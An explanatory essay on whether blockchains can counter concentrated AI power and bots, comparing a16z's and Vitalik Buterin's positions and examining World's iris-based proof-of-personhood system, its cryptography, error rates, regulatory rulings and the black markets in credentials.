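# Blockchains, Concentrated AI Power and Proof of Personhood

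## What blockchains are supposed to do about AI

A blockchain is a shared, append-only record that many computers keep at once, so that no single operator can quietly change it. Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin were the first use and are still the only one most people know. Over the past few years, investors and programmers in that industry have argued that blockchains can also address two problems with AI. The first is that a few big companies largely control it, and they say blockchains can spread that control across many owners and operators. The second is that software can now write, talk and appear on video much as a person would, and they say blockchains can provide a way to tell people from machines online.

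Most of the people making these promises have something to build or sell. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has a crypto arm, founded and run by Chris Dixon, that publishes essays on the subject. World (formerly Worldcoin), co-founded by OpenAI head Sam Altman, scans people's irises and gives each person a single digital ID. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, shares a16z's dislike of central control but worries far more about AI itself.

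### Records, fake crowds and private proofs

*The core functionality of blockchains* (2025) reduces blockchains to two parts: a public place to post messages in an order that everyone accepts, and an interpretation of those messages. When Alice sends Bob a coin, she posts a message that counts as a transfer under the network's rules. The order matters because Alice might also send the same coin to Carol. Only the message that comes first is valid, and no bank has to decide between them. "Smart contracts" are programs that run under the same kind of shared rules, for example to split each payment for a song among the people who made it.

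Anyone can join an open network under as many names as they like, so one party can pose as many participants. This is called a Sybil attack, and it works wherever a system counts accounts as if they were people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on net neutrality, which bots flooded with nearly 18 million comments. Blockchains usually defend themselves by tying influence to computing power ("proof of work") or money ("proof of stake"). Blockchain communities coined "proof of personhood" for a third approach, which requires evidence that an account belongs to a real person who holds no other account in the same system.

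Such evidence could easily become a surveillance tool, and zero-knowledge proofs are a way to reduce that risk. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing about a statement except that it is true. Buterin's example, in *My techno-optimism* (2023), is a passport. The chip in a modern passport holds data with the government's digital signature on it. The holder's phone can check that signature privately and produce a short proof that the holder has a valid passport from a particular country. A website checks the proof without seeing the name or the passport number. To keep one passport from opening two accounts, the phone can also compute a code from the website's name and a secret tied to the passport. The same person then always gets the same code on that site and an unrelated code on every other site, and the whole scheme can work without a blockchain.

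A blockchain adds permanence, which people easily mistake for truth. Suppose someone generates a fake video of a finance minister resigning, computes the file's fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and posts it on a blockchain on Monday. On Friday anyone can confirm that the video going around is exactly the file registered on Monday, even though the minister never resigned. A genuine video can fail the same check if a newspaper compresses it for its website, because compression changes the fingerprint.

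A blockchain also preserves records about people whether or not they are accurate. If an issuer enrolls one man twice by mistake, the blockchain will keep both entries, so someone has to make sure the records are correct before they are added.

### The investors' case

The most compact version of the investors' argument is a16z crypto's *Blockchain innovation will put an AI-powered internet back into users' hands*, an op-ed Dixon wrote for Wired UK in December 2024. It starts from an unwritten bargain in which websites let Google copy and index their pages, and Google sends them visitors, who bring advertising money or recognition. According to George and Dixon (2025), in *AI, Crypto, and Building the Next Internet with a16z's Chris Dixon*, the system still worked even after Google weakened the bargain by showing answers directly in its search results, including answers from Stack Overflow,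 a programming site on whose board Dixon sat.

Dixon argues that AI summaries deprive websites of the traffic people expected when they put online the material that AI systems learn from. A chatbot that has learned from a million recipes can write one out itself, so the reader has no reason to visit a recipe site. Dixon concedes that this is probably better for the reader. He foresees three to five large AI systems replacing a billion websites, a situation he likens to American television in the 1970s, when there were four channels.

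Deepfakes and bots erode trust online by making people doubt what they see. AI also strengthens the biggest technology companies further, because they can afford the most data and computing power. Dixon proposes open networks that users own, which would compete with the large platforms. Smart contracts would let creators set terms for the use of their work, including by AI systems. People would carry identities from site to site and sign statements with them, and digital fingerprints of media files, stored on a blockchain, would expose tampering.

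The diagnosis is stronger than the remedy, because recording a creator's terms on a blockchain does not stop an AI company from copying the work. Dixon's own example is Story Protocol, a blockchain registry for images, music and video, and he explains that its entries mirror a legal agreement under existing copyright law. The courts therefore enforce the terms, and the blockchain provides a convenient public catalog of them. This is more modest than enforcement by code, but it could still be worth having, because a small artist cannot negotiate with OpenAI the way a large picture agency can.

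The argument about concentration is also in some tension with Dixon's remarks in the same interview that chatbots show no strong network effects (the tendency of a service to become more useful as more people join) and that users can switch between them fairly easily. He wonders how AI companies will avoid a price war. If he is right, the danger of a few permanent winners comes mostly from the cost of data and computing, and a network that users own has to beat the large companies on those costs. Dixon leaves the question open, saying the answer "doesn't have to be a crypto-based solution."

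a16z crypto's *AI needs crypto* is less tentative and gives five reasons:

- Proof of personhood makes it cheap to be one participant and expensive to be thousands.
- Decentralized identity keeps any single issuer from revoking people's access, charging them fees or helping to spy on them.
- AI agents, meaning programs that act on a person's behalf, need a portable "passport" that works across applications.
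- Those agents will make huge numbers of tiny payments, which ordinary payment systems handle badly.
- Zero-knowledge proofs let people prove a fact, such as being old enough to drink, without handing over data that an impersonator could use.

Some of these reasons depend on blockchains more than others. Payments are the most natural fit, since blockchains were originally built to move money between strangers. Privacy comes from zero-knowledge proofs, which work just as well when a website checks them on its own server. The essay's example of making impersonation harder is World ID, and it describes getting a second ID as "almost impossible." If that is true, it is because of the iris check, since the blockchain cannot verify whose eye was scanned.

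The argument about issuers is the most interesting of the five. A company or ministry that controls everyone's online identity would hold enormous power, and a public record with open rules could limit what it can do after enrollment. For instance, any website could accept the credential without asking permission. But somebody still decides who gets enrolled, even if the record is decentralized. a16z crypto's *AI x crypto crossovers*, a longer list of eleven uses, acknowledges that proof of personhood does not yet appear to have many real uses at meaningful scale, but expects network effects to fix that.

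### Buterin's d/acc

Dixon's op-ed opens by telling the "doomers" that AI will not end the world, but Buterin takes seriously the possibility that a superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability, could kill everyone. He wrote *My techno-optimism* in reply to a manifesto by a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen, which called for faster technological development and freer markets in nearly every area. Buterin agrees that technology has done immense good and that delaying it does harm, but he makes an exception for AI because he sees it as a new kind of mind that could overtake people.

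Buterin also fears what AI could do for rulers. Dictators have always needed soldiers, clerks and informers, who can refuse orders or fail to pay attention. He suggests that with automated armies and surveillance, a five-person board might keep control of an entire country. He therefore distrusts plans that rely on a small group using extreme power well. He polled his followers on whether they would rather have a monopolist control a dangerous technology or see it delayed by ten years. They overwhelmingly chose the delay, whichever monopolist he named.

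His alternative is d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. It calls for speeding up technologies that make defense easier than attack and do not require a powerful center. He often cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped a loose federation survive among stronger neighbors. Air filters and fast vaccines similarly help defend against pandemics, and secure software helps defend against hackers. His standard example of a defense against misleading information is Community Notes, the system on X that surfaces corrections that people of opposing politics both find helpful.

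Blockchains are one part of this program. Buterin describes them as a "shared hard drive" on which people can build economic and social structures without a central operator. They can also serve as a fallback against Sybil attacks, since a fee for each action makes spam expensive even when nobody shows identification. His follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), adds that cryptocurrency users are willing early testers. They also fund research into secure hardware and mathematically verified software because they need to protect their money from thieves, and their experiments with funding public goods could support open vaccines or medical devices.

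In the same post, Buterin complains about people who are excited about "decentralized AI" but pay too little attention to defense. He names nobody, but the description fits a16z quite well. Spreading a dangerous technology widely may prevent one group from ruling everyone. But if attack is easy, catastrophe stays likely and somebody can always seize power by offering protection. Spreading the technology also doesn't help if AI systems as a whole push humans aside.

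Buterin's critics in AI safety replied that his program would be fine if strong AI were 50 years away, but that human-level AI was probably about three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. He found this the most compelling objection, and it led him to consider regulation. He would prefer to make users and the companies that build or offer AI legally liable for harm, and perhaps also the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks. If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one or two years.

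Under the proposal, manufacturers would put a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware but not consumer devices. Each week the chip would need new digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, and the machine would stop if any of the three were missing. The signatures would be identical for every machine, so the bodies could not keep one data center running while shutting down another. The chip could optionally require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, which would prevent secret authorizations.

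That last detail is the blockchain's only role in the scheme. Everyone would still have to trust the chip's makers, the inspectors and the signing bodies, and any one of those bodies could halt most of the world's AI by declining to sign. That is an odd feature for a program that opposes central power. Buterin defends the all-or-nothing design on the grounds that it treats everyone alike and makes it hard for governments to exempt their own militaries. He also calls the pause a stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

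a16z has given room to both sides of this quarrel. Eddy Lazzarin of its crypto arm moderated a debate between Buterin and the entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon on whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, which the firm posted as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Lazzarin has also recorded an episode with the title "The Case Against an AI Pause."

Buterin has kept adding to his position in 2026. On January 1, he called for Ethereum to become central infrastructure for a freer and more open internet (Roberts, 2026). In February, he outlined an alternative to the race for human-level AI, in which people run models on their own machines and pay privately to use remote ones, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Vitalik Buterin advocates Ethereum-based decentralized AI alternative* (2026). The website erdscribe reports that, in the same plan, Ethereum would serve as an economic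 layer through which separate AI systems could deal with one another.

Buterin's newest essay answers the writer Scott Alexander and attacks what the two call Plan C. Under that plan, a safety-minded laboratory would gain a decisive lead, stop its rivals worldwide, make its AI safe in private and share the proceeds later. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, he objects that several laboratories could adopt the plan at once, and each would then treat the others as the threat. He would rather spread defensive AI tools widely. He also suggests splitting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, physically across jurisdictions so that no organization holds the full set. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* also lists public access to model weights, cryptographic checks and oversight across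 borders among his proposals. Some of the cryptographic checks might run on a blockchain, but the other proposals do not need one.

### Personhood credentials as a yardstick

Adler and colleagues provide the most useful standard for judging the promise to tell people from machines. The group of 32 includes staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and a16z crypto, as well as academics and privacy advocates. They define a personhood credential as a digital certificate whose issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not received one from that issuer before. A system of these credentials must meet two requirements.

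A credential limit means that each issuer gives each person at most one credential. The issuer checks for repeat enrollment and uses expiry dates or regular rechecks to limit theft and transfer. Unlinkable pseudonymity means that a person uses a different pseudonym, an app-specific ID, at each service. The issuer cannot see where people use their credentials, and services cannot connect one person's pseudonyms, even if the issuer and services pool their records.

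The proposal calls for several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single authority for permission to take part online. With five issuers, a person can hold at most five credentials, so someone who wants 10,000 accounts on a site that allows one account per credential needs the credentials of at least 2,000 people. That is much harder than renting a server. The scheme limits how many accounts one party can run and how often a banned user can come back. It does not keep AI-written text off a website, since any holder can hand an account over to an AI agent.

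According to the paper, other defenses do worse against capable AI. AI can solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop bots. Subscription fees shut out poorer users. Selfie identity checks collect more information than a website needs, and AI can fake the selfies. Phone numbers are too easy to get in bulk.

Personhood credentials avoid these problems only if two assumptions hold: AI cannot pass as a person offline, and it cannot break the best cryptography. The offline check could be a visit in person, or a document such as a passport that once required a visit. The cryptographic assumption looked safer in 2024 than it does now. *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports Buterin's concern that advances in AI could weaken the systems that protect encrypted messages and blockchains. An attacker who could forge an issuer's signature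 could issue credentials without enrolling anyone. Storing the credentials on a blockchain would not help, because blockchains also depend on digital signatures.

The paper does not favor any type of issuer. A government could give a credential to everyone with a tax number, while other issuers might rely on biometrics or on people vouching for those they know. The definition does not mention blockchains. The paper also avoids the phrase "proof of personhood" because projects under that name often have narrower aims, such as handing out a cryptocurrency, and often require uniqueness worldwide.

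They name four areas where credentials could do harm. People who cannot get a credential may lose access to services. People who doubt its privacy may speak less freely, and a government that issues credentials might force websites to hand over records. Issuers and large services could gain power over everyone else. The system also has to withstand attacks and mistakes by any party.

### Who stands to gain

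The people making these arguments often have a stake in the solutions they propose. Dixon says that a16z has invested in World, Story Protocol and the computing network Gensyn. The firm states in its standard disclosure that it is "acting in its own financial interest" in token projects. Lazzarin co-wrote the credentials paper, as did three people from OpenAI. Altman co-founded OpenAI, whose products make bots more convincing, and World, which offers a way to counter such bots. Buterin co-founded the blockchain that he wants at the center of a freer internet.

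In *Worldcoin: a solution in search of its problem*, published in Citation Needed in July 2023, the cryptocurrency industry critic Molly White described Altman as selling the antidote to a poison he also sells. More specifically, she argued that the project's purpose kept changing. By her account, the main stated goal after the project emerged in 2019 was to redistribute wealth. At the height of the cryptocurrency boom, the goals were to bring in new users and solve the Sybil problem. The emphasis on AI came once AI was fashionable and Altman had become its best-known face.

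The best reply is that all three stories need the same technology. To give every person an equal share of a new currency, a project must make sure that nobody collects twice, and a website that limits each person to one account needs the same check. A project can find a good use for its technology late. White grants that stopping bots is "inarguably becoming more important." She also questioned whether highly sophisticated AI was close, and that doubt is less convincing now.

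The reply does not answer every objection, though. World pays people in its own token, WLD, for enrolling, and had set aside a quarter of the supply for insiders by the time White wrote. Those choices make sense for launching a currency but are a liability for a bot filter, because the payment gives people a reason to enroll even if they do not want a credential. White already described a black market in which buyers paid others to sign up and hand over the account.

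## Enrolling each person once with an iris scan

World pays people to enroll, so it has to detect anyone who comes back for a second payment. It does this with the Orb, a device about the size of a football that photographs both irises. Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, chose a strange and expensive method, but there are decent reasons for it.

### Why irises

A CAPTCHA, even one that AI couldn't solve, would only show that a human was present, and one person could solve a thousand of them to open a thousand accounts. A passport is better evidence, but many people have none and some have two. WorldDAO's *The Orb*, a chapter from a copy of World's white paper, argues that an iris-scanning device is the only approach that resists fraud and still lets anyone sign up, wherever they live. World makes such a device, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but good independent data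 supports at least the case against using faces.

The figures come from John Daugman's *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* (2023). Daugman, a computer scientist at Cambridge, developed the iris codes that World's system builds on. A good face recognition program wrongly matches about one in 1,000 pairs of strangers. This is fine for unlocking a phone, which compares a face with a single stored one. But 38 strangers form 703 pairs, so a false match among them is more likely than not. Face recognition also can't tell identical twins apart, but their irises differ as much as those of strangers.

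World now accepts weaker evidence too. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), World ID has three tiers, and people can use a selfie or a government ID instead of visiting an Orb. A selfie may be enough for a website that wants to slow bots down, but it can't guarantee one account per person among millions, especially when people try to cheat. In *BioBind*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested a face-based duplicate check on people who deliberately changed their appearance, and 1.8% of their attempts to enroll again succeeded.

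### One enrollment, step by step

WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, from the same white paper, describes the basic procedure. The user's phone first generates a long random secret, s, and computes H(s), where H is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The phone passes H(s) to the Orb as a QR code, so the two devices never have to connect.

The Orb checks that a live human is in front of it rather than a photograph or a glass eye, takes pictures of both irises and turns them into iris codes. Software filters measure the iris texture at many points and at several scales and angles. The Orb keeps only two bits from each measurement, which record the position of the light and dark pattern but not its strength. This keeps the code fairly stable when the picture is dim or blurred. The pictures stay on the device by default.

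Codes from two different eyes differ in about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. Codes from the same eye differ in far fewer, so the system declares a match when the share of differing bits falls below a threshold. In the 2024 system described in *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024), each code had 12,800 bits and came with a mask marking the parts that eyelashes or eyelids hid. The system tried 31 slightly rotated versions of each new code, because people tilt their heads.

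The newcomer's iris codes must then be compared with everyone else's. Tools for Humanity used to do this on its own server, so it held everyone's codes. In 2024, World switched to multi-party computation, in which several computers do the comparison together without any of them having access to a code.

The Orb hides each piece of the code as the starting height of a straight line with a random slope, and gives each of three computers one point on the line. A single point is compatible with every starting height, so it reveals nothing about that piece, but any two points determine the line and therefore the piece hidden in it.

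The computers can still do arithmetic on their points. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the bits of two codes, the number of positions where they differ is Σaᵢ + Σbᵢ − 2Σaᵢbᵢ. (Two ones give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and a one and a zero give 1.) Each computer adds and multiplies its own points, the three exchange some randomized intermediate results, and together they compare the total with the threshold.

If the newcomer matches nobody, the computers store the fragments for future checks, and World's software adds H(s) to a public list on a blockchain. The iris code does not go on the blockchain.

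The 2024 benchmark ran at 4.29 billion comparisons a second, with eight Nvidia H100 processors for each of the three parties and about 4.2 million codes in the database. In May 2025, World launched a successor to that system, anonymized multi-party computation (AMPC). Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) gives its speed as about 50 million comparisons a second. Most of the difference is probably due to the older figure counting every rotation of each eye separately. Dividing that figure by 62 gives about 69 million. AMPC also hides the masks and reveals only whether there was a match, whereas the earlier system revealed how close each pair of codes was.

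Checking everyone against everyone takes more computation as the list grows. Inversed Tech's *Biometric security at any scale*, a contractor's account of its work for World, describes a replacement that was still rolling out in 2025. The new method arranges the codes in a graph and moves from each code to more similar neighbors, so it can skip most of the database. According to Inversed Tech's *MPCv3 HNSW Specification Document*, this introduces a controllable amount of random error, which means the search will sometimes miss a duplicate.

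### Logging in without showing the eye

After enrollment, a person uses the secret s instead of an iris scan. Suppose Alice wants to vote in an online poll that allows one vote per person. Her phone computes an app-specific ID, H(s, poll), and a zero-knowledge proof that she knows a secret whose hash is on the public list and that she computed the ID from that same secret. The poll's operator checks the proof against the list and looks up whether the ID has voted before.

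The operator learns that some enrolled person is voting and whether that person has already voted. It doesn't learn which entry on the list is Alice's, or anything about her eyes. On a dating site her ID would be H(s, dating site), so as long as s stays secret, she has the unlinkable pseudonyms that the personhood credentials paper calls for. Anyone who stole s could compute Alice's ID for every service and trace her activity on all of them.

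The version that WorldDAO describes had a smaller leak. A phone needs up-to-date data from the list to build its proof, and with a billion users, downloading the whole list would take gigabytes. Most phones would therefore request the data from an indexing server, which could then link the phone's internet address to an entry on the list.

World redesigned the login in April 2026. World ID 4.0 lets people recover their accounts after losing a phone and replace their keys, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. Under the simple scheme, a new s would give Alice a new ID in the poll and a second vote. World's code now computes the IDs with the help of outside servers. With this kind of design, according to Ethereum IPTF, a leaked secret alone no longer exposes a person's past IDs, but logging in depends on a committee of servers that has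 to be online and honest.

### How often the check goes wrong

A duplicate check can fail by rejecting an honest newcomer who happens to resemble somebody on the list, or by missing a person who is already there. The risk to honest newcomers grows with the list. If each comparison with a stranger produces a false match with probability f, and the comparisons are independent, a newcomer avoids all N of them with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance of a wrongful rejection is therefore

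1 − (1 − f)^N.

Suppose f, the chance that the scans of two different people falsely match, is one in a billion. With 18 million people enrolled, roughly World's present size, the system wrongly rejects about 1.8% of honest newcomers. With a billion enrolled, it rejects 63%. Keeping the rejection rate at 1% with a billion people requires an f of around one in 100 billion.

Iris scans can be accurate enough to enroll each person only once. Daugman predicted a false-match rate of one in 1.1 billion if two scans count as a match when up to 30% of their bits disagree, and one in 92 billion if the limit is 28%. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) checked such predictions with 1.2 trillion comparisons between two populations with no members in common. It measured a rate of one in 40 billion at the 28% limit. At that rate, a system with a billion users would mistake about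 2.5% of newcomers for existing users and reject them.

The usual way to do better is to use both eyes. WorldDAO's *Biometrics* cites Daugman's older published rates for a single eye, a false-match rate of 1.1 in 10 million and a missed-match rate of 0.014%, and says World's software performs at about that level. If a match on either eye counts as a duplicate, those rates imply that about two-thirds of honest newcomers would be wrongly rejected once five million people had enrolled. If both eyes must match, the false-match rate is squared, and only about one honest newcomer in 80,000 would be wrongly rejected at a billion users. World concludes that it needs the both-eyes rule to enroll billions. However, Bloemen and colleagues describe the second eye in the 2024 system as extra protection against missed duplicates, which sounds more like the either-eye rule.

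Requiring both eyes to match makes cheating easier, because a bad picture of one eye is enough to hide a repeat enrollment. At Daugman's rates, the system would still miss about one returning person in 3,600. Rates for another leading algorithm in the same white paper imply nearly one in eleven. The newest independent figure, from NIST (2026), is for an algorithm other than World's. With 500,000 people enrolled and both eyes in use, it missed 0.6% of returning people when NIST allowed it to wrongly flag one unenrolled person in 1,000. These miss rates don't depend on the size of the list, because a cheat only has to avoid matching their own earlier scan.

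False matches are also more likely in some ethnic groups than others. Daugman finds that some groups' irises are less random, with West African irises near the low end. For a single eye at the same threshold, his capacity figures imply a false-match rate almost 60 times higher for the group with the least random irises than for the group with the most. The both-eyes rule would make even the higher rate tiny, but World has recruited heavily in Africa and should publish its error rates by group.

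Even if iris comparison makes no errors, one person may be able to enroll twice by exploiting a race condition that Wang and colleagues describe. The person opens two enrollments at once, and the system checks both against a list that doesn't yet contain them, finds no match, and issues two credentials. The 2024 system also compared people within each batch with one another, which blocks the simplest version of this attack. Wang and colleagues could not establish from World's published protocol that it rules out the race condition in general, but they did not audit the live system.

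### Who has to be trusted

The other computers accept an iris code because a genuine Orb signed it, so anyone who extracted an Orb's signing key could submit fake iris codes, each one unique. Neither the multi-party computation nor the blockchain would detect them. WorldDAO calls the Orb the only trusted component, but it also says that a single service run by the project submitted new entries to the list. The blockchain checked only that this service had updated the list correctly.

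Control of the fragments is now more dispersed. The AMPC operators are the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, South Korea's KAIST and a center at UC Berkeley. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* confirms that neither the World Foundation nor Tools for Humanity runs a node. This is better than one company holding every code, but it still depends on most operators being honest and, in the published design, on all of them following the protocol. Any two of the three parties in that design could pool their points and recover the codes. The nodes also run on machines rented from Amazon, so the operators share a hardware provider.

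Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) argues that deleting the pictures doesn't remove the danger, because the system still stores data derived from the iris, which thieves could steal. Splitting the codes makes theft much harder, but a person whose iris code leaks can't change their irises.

Anyone can check logins or run an indexing server, so these functions are decentralized, but control over the rules is concentrated. The Foundation's contracts run on World Chain, the project's own blockchain, and a governance board that World set up supervises changes to AMPC and admits new operators. World Assets, a company in the British Virgin Islands, issues the WLD tokens. Biometric Update's *World rebrand comes with governance shuffle, promise of decentralized ownership* reports that token holders can make recommendations, which the Foundation's directors must try to carry out,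 subject to their legal duties. A handful of directors therefore have the final say, much as they would at an ordinary company.

### What journalists, regulators and courts found

In April 2022, Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi published an investigation in MIT Technology Review of how Tools for Humanity enrolled people in the field. They interviewed more than 35 people in six countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and Sudan, and found deceptive recruitment, more data collection than the company admitted, and people who did not understand what they were agreeing to. Richard Nieva and Aman Sethi of BuzzFeed News found people who had given their scans for a currency they still couldn't collect. Alex Blania, who runs Tools for Humanity, replied that the reporters had looked at the testing operation of a small, young company.

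Regulators later raised many of the same complaints, the most damaging of which has been that people were paid to consent. Kenya's data protection commissioner found in September 2023 that Tools for Humanity had breached the right to privacy, according to CIPIT, a research center at Strathmore University. Kenya's High Court went further in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), where Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled that World had scanned people without the impact assessment that Kenyan law requires, and that consent obtained with cryptocurrency was invalid. She gave World seven days to delete the data under the commissioner's supervision, according to the law firm Michalsons. Katiba Institute, which brought the case, has since welcomed the deletion.

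This was a final judgment after a full case, but it did not outlaw iris scanning. The ban covers collection without a proper assessment or with paid consent, so World could in principle return if it completed an assessment and stopped paying. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority likewise barred World from offering money or tokens for scans. World appealed, and the authority upheld the ban that March. In autumn 2025, the Philippine privacy commission also objected to the payments when it ordered World to stop all data processing. World said it would appeal, according to Biometric Update's *World Biometrics News*.

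Hong Kong's privacy commissioner objected that World collected too much data. After completing an investigation, the commissioner concluded in May 2024 that World had scanned 8,302 people there, did not need their face images, and was not justified in keeping data for up to ten years to train AI. The commissioner therefore ordered World to stop scanning people in Hong Kong. World maintained that it had acted lawfully.

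In Spain and Portugal, the complaints concerned children, poor information and people's inability to withdraw consent. In March 2024, Spain's authority suspended World for three months and Portugal's for 90 days, while the data protection authority in Bavaria, where World has its European base, investigated for the whole EU. A court challenge to Spain's suspension failed, and World then agreed to stay out of Spain until the end of the year or until Bavaria decided.

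Bavaria's December 2024 decision required World to let people erase their iris data in line with EU law, and to delete some data it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. World appealed. It argues that the split codes are anonymous, in which case the right to erasure would not apply to them.

The dispute exposes a conflict between letting people delete their data and enrolling each person only once. If people could erase every trace of their iris, they could enroll again the next day and collect another payment. To prevent this, World has to keep a permanent record derived from each person's iris, though cryptography can limit who reads it.

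Other actions had different grounds. Indonesia suspended World's services in May 2025 over the registration of its local operators. South Korea fined the project in 2024. In October 2025, Colombia ordered an "immediate and permanent" closure over data protection failures. In November, Thailand ordered a halt to scanning and the deletion of biometric data. Biometric Update also reported a raid on a Thai exchange dealing in WLD.

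World generally answers that its system protects privacy better than its critics allow. Tiago Sada, the chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, told Fortune in October 2026 that "everything is open source and auditable." That is a fair reply to fears about stolen iris codes, but it doesn't do much to address a judge's view that World bought the consent of poor people in Nairobi.

### From a billion people to Zoom calls

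World set out to enroll a billion people. It had 9,678,662 verified people at the end of 2024, according to Biometric Update's *World caps landmark year as it aims to define human*, and a little over 17 million by early 2026. The later figure is under 2% of the goal, and at the pace between those dates, enrolling the rest would take well over a century.

World's finances have also been uneven. It raised $135 million in 2025. PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026) reports that the project laid off staff in June 2026 and that the World Foundation raised another $52.5 million a month later.

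World's newest customers are companies. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) describes a blue badge that marks verified people on Zoom calls, and lists Bain Capital and the fund manager VanEck among the firms adopting World's technology. The financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enroll employees. Deepfaked colleagues are a real threat to a firm that moves large sums based on a video call, so the product may well sell. But the badge is supposed to show that people are who they claim to be, which is different from counting each human once. The global iris database is meant to stop people from getting a second World ID, and Bain Capital has little reason to care whether an employee has one.

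## Keeping credentials from being sold, rented or demanded

Even if World's iris check never made a mistake and each person got exactly one World ID, a company that wanted 10,000 accounts could still pay 10,000 people for theirs. The Orb examines a person's eyes only once, and a buyer can use the secret that people log in with afterward just as well as the original owner can.

A strict enrollment check still helps, because it puts a price on fake accounts. In 2023, buyers reportedly paid as little as $30 for a World ID. At that price, 10,000 accounts would cost $300,000, which is far too much for most spammers but cheap for anyone trying to swing an online vote with $10 million at stake.

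### The trade in World IDs

The $30 figure comes from the Chinese outlet BlockBeats, which reported in May 2023 that people in China, where World did not operate, were buying credentials from Cambodia, Kenya and a few other countries. World acknowledged the problem the same day, according to The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023). World put the number at "a few hundred instances" out of 1.7 million sign-ups, and told Gizmodo that sellers were passing on World IDs rather than iris scans (*OpenAI Founder's Worldcoin Reportedly Perpetuates Black Market for Iris Data*).

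The Orb uses a QR code to identify which phone to enroll, so a buyer could apparently send a picture of their own code to a seller abroad, who would then enroll the buyer's phone with their own eye scan. World switched to QR codes that keep changing, which makes this harder.

The best-documented case is from Singapore, where police arrested five people in August 2024 on suspicion of running an unlicensed payment service. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested For Suspected Involvement* (2024), three of them allegedly recruited people to sign up for Worldcoin and then bought their accounts and tokens for cash. Officers seized more than 200 phones. By mid-September the police were investigating seven people, according to The Star's *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024).

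Morse's article *Grifters reportedly scammed Worldcoin out of almost $700,000 in crypto* recounts a DL News report that a group in Berlin paid refugees, homeless people and people with addictions to sign up and hand over their WLD tokens. World was giving out 10 tokens per sign-up, and the price peaked at a little over $11, so the group needed at least about 6,000 sign-ups if the whole $700,000 came from those grants. The group wanted the tokens rather than the accounts, but someone who sells their tokens for cash would probably sell their account too.

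The newest claim is an allegation from April 2026, when the crypto investigator ZachXBT accused World of having created a black market for verified accounts (Basu, 2026, *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water*). AMBCrypto quotes him as saying the trade happens on Telegram, but his remark is about "KYC'd accounts," meaning any accounts that have passed an identity check, so it doesn't establish how many World IDs are for sale. World may not know either, because a buyer's logins look exactly like the seller's.

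World's main countermeasure is Face Auth, which it began testing in September 2024 to curb sales and thefts of credentials, as Haig reports in *Worldcoin Pilots 'Face Auth' Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*. The user takes a selfie, and the phone compares it with a picture the Orb took at enrollment. That picture stays encrypted on the phone, according to a press release in The Manila Times (2024).

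Face Auth should stop a seller from handing over an ID and disappearing, at least in apps that require it. But the phone belongs to the buyer, who has a strong incentive to tamper with it. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman point out in *Compressed to 0* that World concedes in its white paper that there is "no absolute assurance" that a phone is running the right code or that its camera input is genuine.

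World also announced resets in December 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin adds face biometrics, major consumer platforms in digital ID upgrade*. Someone who returns to an Orb can replace their World ID, so a seller could take the money and then cancel the ID they sold, which should make buyers wary. Buterin discussed this kind of reissuing in a 2023 essay on biometric proof of personhood. Neither measure stops a person from coming back every week to take a selfie for pay.

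### Idena's human farms

Renting of this kind nearly destroyed Idena, a blockchain that launched in August 2019 and promised each person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards. Idena tests people with puzzles called FLIPs, which members make for one another, rather than with biometrics. Each FLIP shows the same four pictures in two orders, one of which tells a story, such as someone mixing flour into a dough and frying it to make pancakes.

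Every one to three weeks, everyone took the test at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. This made it hard for one person to keep more than one account, though Ohlhaver and her coauthors guess that a few very quick people managed two, or very rarely three.

Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked up 20% of each account's earnings as a stake, and withdrawing the stake destroyed the account. A seller who had kept a copy of the account's secret key could take the buyer's money and then withdraw the stake, leaving the buyer with nothing. The buyer would also have had to keep passing the test.

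The two defenses kept bots out and kept a market in accounts from taking hold. But operators, whom Ohlhaver and colleagues call "puppeteers," paid people to take the test and kept the keys themselves. The stake didn't deter the operators, because many of the people solving the puzzles had never had a key and couldn't withdraw anything. A Russian operator admitted in December 2020 to finding more than 500 willing people. An Indonesian operator had over 1,400 paid accounts, and a video from an Egyptian operator shows children taking part.

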